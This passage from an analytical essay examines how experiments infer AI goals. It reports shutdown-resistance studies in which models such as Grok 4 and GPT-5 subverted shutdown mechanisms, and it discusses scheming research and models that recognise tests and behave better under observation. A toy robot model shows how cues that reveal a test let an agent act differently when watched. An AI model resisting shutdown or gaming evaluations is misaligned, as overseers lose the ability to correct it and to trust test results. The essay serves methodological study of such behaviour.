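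The experimenters then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, gave a hint about monkeys, and moved on to the banana once the user said it. This fits how the definition treats means, although the prompt nearly gave GPT-4 the plan. These trials also show only that GPT-4 could pursue a goal the experimenters gave it, not that it had any goals of its own.

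In the last trial, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text with instructions for making an explosive into English, and it did. When the user made the same request but named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives, since it refused when that outcome was guaranteed.

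Ward and colleagues offer two readings of this result. In the first, GPT-4 had not connected the text with the explosive until the user named it, much as the murderous nephew did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. GPT-4 had not intended to teach anyone about explosives, and the added sentence corrected its beliefs. In the second, GPT-4 knew what the text was from the start. OpenAI had trained it to be both helpful and harmless, and naming the explosive shifted the balance between those goals. In that case, they say, GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user about explosives.

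On the second reading, the trial was finkish, because the words meant to reveal a goal altered it. But the added sentence changed two things at once, so we can't even tell which of them made GPT-4 refuse:

| | The user doesn't name the explosive | The user names the explosive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user doesn't claim to know how to make it | GPT-4 translates | Not reported |
| The user claims to know how to make it | Not reported | GPT-4 refuses |

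If GPT-4 refused whenever the user named the explosive, and translated otherwise, the claim to know already would be irrelevant and the trial would provide no evidence of an intention to teach. This result still wouldn't show which of the two readings is right, so the experimenters could also ask GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the French text describes. If it identified the explosive without help, the first reading would be much less plausible.

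### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) report a larger study of whether models resist being switched off, with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Each model worked on a simple task in a computer environment that included a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the mechanism to complete the task.

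These models may have resisted shutdown only to finish their task, which was part of their instructions, so their resistance alone doesn't show that they had a goal of surviving. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, therefore tested a series of clearer instructions in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*. One asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. The next made this a strict requirement, and the last gave it priority "over literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, though some of OpenAI's models still often resisted.

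*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a review, reports that Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 67% of the time after the experimenters clarified that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. When they gave the shutdown priority over everything else, it resisted 2% of the time. The review suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence *against* widespread resistance.

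In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, researchers read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's environment and concluded that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they specified that allowing the shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. According to the review, the team eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining what the models had to do to allow the shutdown.

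These experiments varied the wording, but by ranking one instruction above another they also changed what the model had reason to do, so they rule out fewer motives than they might seem to. One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* thought another explanation fitted the data better than ambiguity did. In this explanation, the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but doesn't find this reason strong enough to override an explicit instruction. Another commenter replied that instruction-following was enough to explain the results, given that a shutdown would prevent the model from completing this particular task.

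The experimenters could help settle this with a guarantee test, in which they tell the model that another system will complete the task if it shuts down.

| What the model wants | Original instruction | Shutdown has priority | Another system will finish the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To finish its task | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| To survive, whatever its instructions | Resists | Resists | Resists |
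| To survive, unless an instruction clearly forbids resistance | Resists | Complies | Resists |

If a model complies when the shutdown has priority, that rules out only the middle row. The guarantee would distinguish between the other two. It would also need a control, because mentioning another system might make the shutdown seem more official. For this, the experimenters could tell some models that another system will take over a *different* task.

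Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than in the user's message. None of the motives in the table predicts this, so part of what these trials measure may be how models weigh text in different places. The 2% that remained for Grok 4 could likewise reflect either a persistent goal or an occasional failure to follow instructions.

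### The chimpanzee's teachers

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on "scheming", in which AI systems seem to pursue hidden goals, and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee named Nim, concluded from film of the sessions that Nim had largely been copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming had similar faults, in that it relied too much on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions and clear hypotheses, and described models in terms that assumed they had human motives.

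Researchers can justify publishing a striking example because one case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. If a model disables a shutdown mechanism, engineers have a problem whether its goal was to survive or to finish some arithmetic. But this argument doesn't justify claims about which goal the model had. The goal also matters to the engineers, because rewording an instruction should work on a model whose goal is to finish its task but might not work on one whose goal is to survive.

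The criticism applies more to some of the trials above than to others. The ambulance trial had no control, while "apple" was a good control for "banana". The shutdown experiments compared many wordings over many trials, so they are not anecdotes. However, they varied the instructions more thoroughly than they varied the model's reasons for resisting.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also notice when someone is testing them. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random piece of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

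This ability matters only if it affects what models do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported training two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became less common if it made the models aware of being tested and more common if it made them unaware.

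Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they thought someone was watching. A model that avoids covert actions under observation could be like Jones₂, who obeys the threat, or like Jones₃, who would have obeyed it but has his own reasons. Altering the model's reasoning can remove the threat while leaving the situation the same. The test is still imperfect, because the model must continue from reasoning it did not write, which may seem odd to it or suggest a different conclusion.

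Anthropic instead intervened inside a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, the model wrote that it suspected a test, according to its system card (the report published with the model in September 2025). Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with recognising tests and suppressed them while the model was running. Misaligned behaviour then became more common in some of the tests.

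This comes closer to Lewis's repair than any change to the prompt could, since the researchers were trying to leave the model's goals in place and disable whatever responds to the test. As with his repair, the difficulty is identifying the right internal property. A pattern that is active when a situation seems staged might also be active when a request seems suspicious. Suppressing it could then make the model behave worse by making it less wary, even if its good behavior had never depended on thinking it was being tested. Suppressing an unrelated pattern to the same degree would show whether any disturbance of this size makes the model behave worse, but it wouldn't rule out reduced wariness as the cause.

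Testers can also make tests harder to recognise. Consider again the robot that gains 3 units by taking *a*₁ instead of *a*₂, and loses 20 if it does so in a test. It should take *a*₂ whenever it thinks the probability of a test is above 3/20, or 0.15. Suppose that one occasion in ten is a test, and that a certain clue, such as an unusually tidy corridor, is present in 80% of tests and 10% of ordinary occasions. (These numbers are invented.)

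| What the robot sees | Probability that it is in a test | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clue | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 0.47 | *a*₂ |
| No clue | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81) ≈ 0.02 | *a*₁ |

The robot takes *a*₂ in 80% of tests but *a*₁ on 90% of ordinary occasions, so its behaviour in tests is almost the reverse of its usual behaviour. If the tester makes the clue equally common in tests and on ordinary occasions, the robot always estimates the probability of a test as 0.1 and takes *a*₁ every time.

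The tester must also keep tests rare. If one occasion in five were a test and the robot couldn't tell which, it would take *a*₂ every time. The tests would then perfectly predict its ordinary behaviour for as long as it expected them to continue, but the tester would still be wrong about what it wanted.
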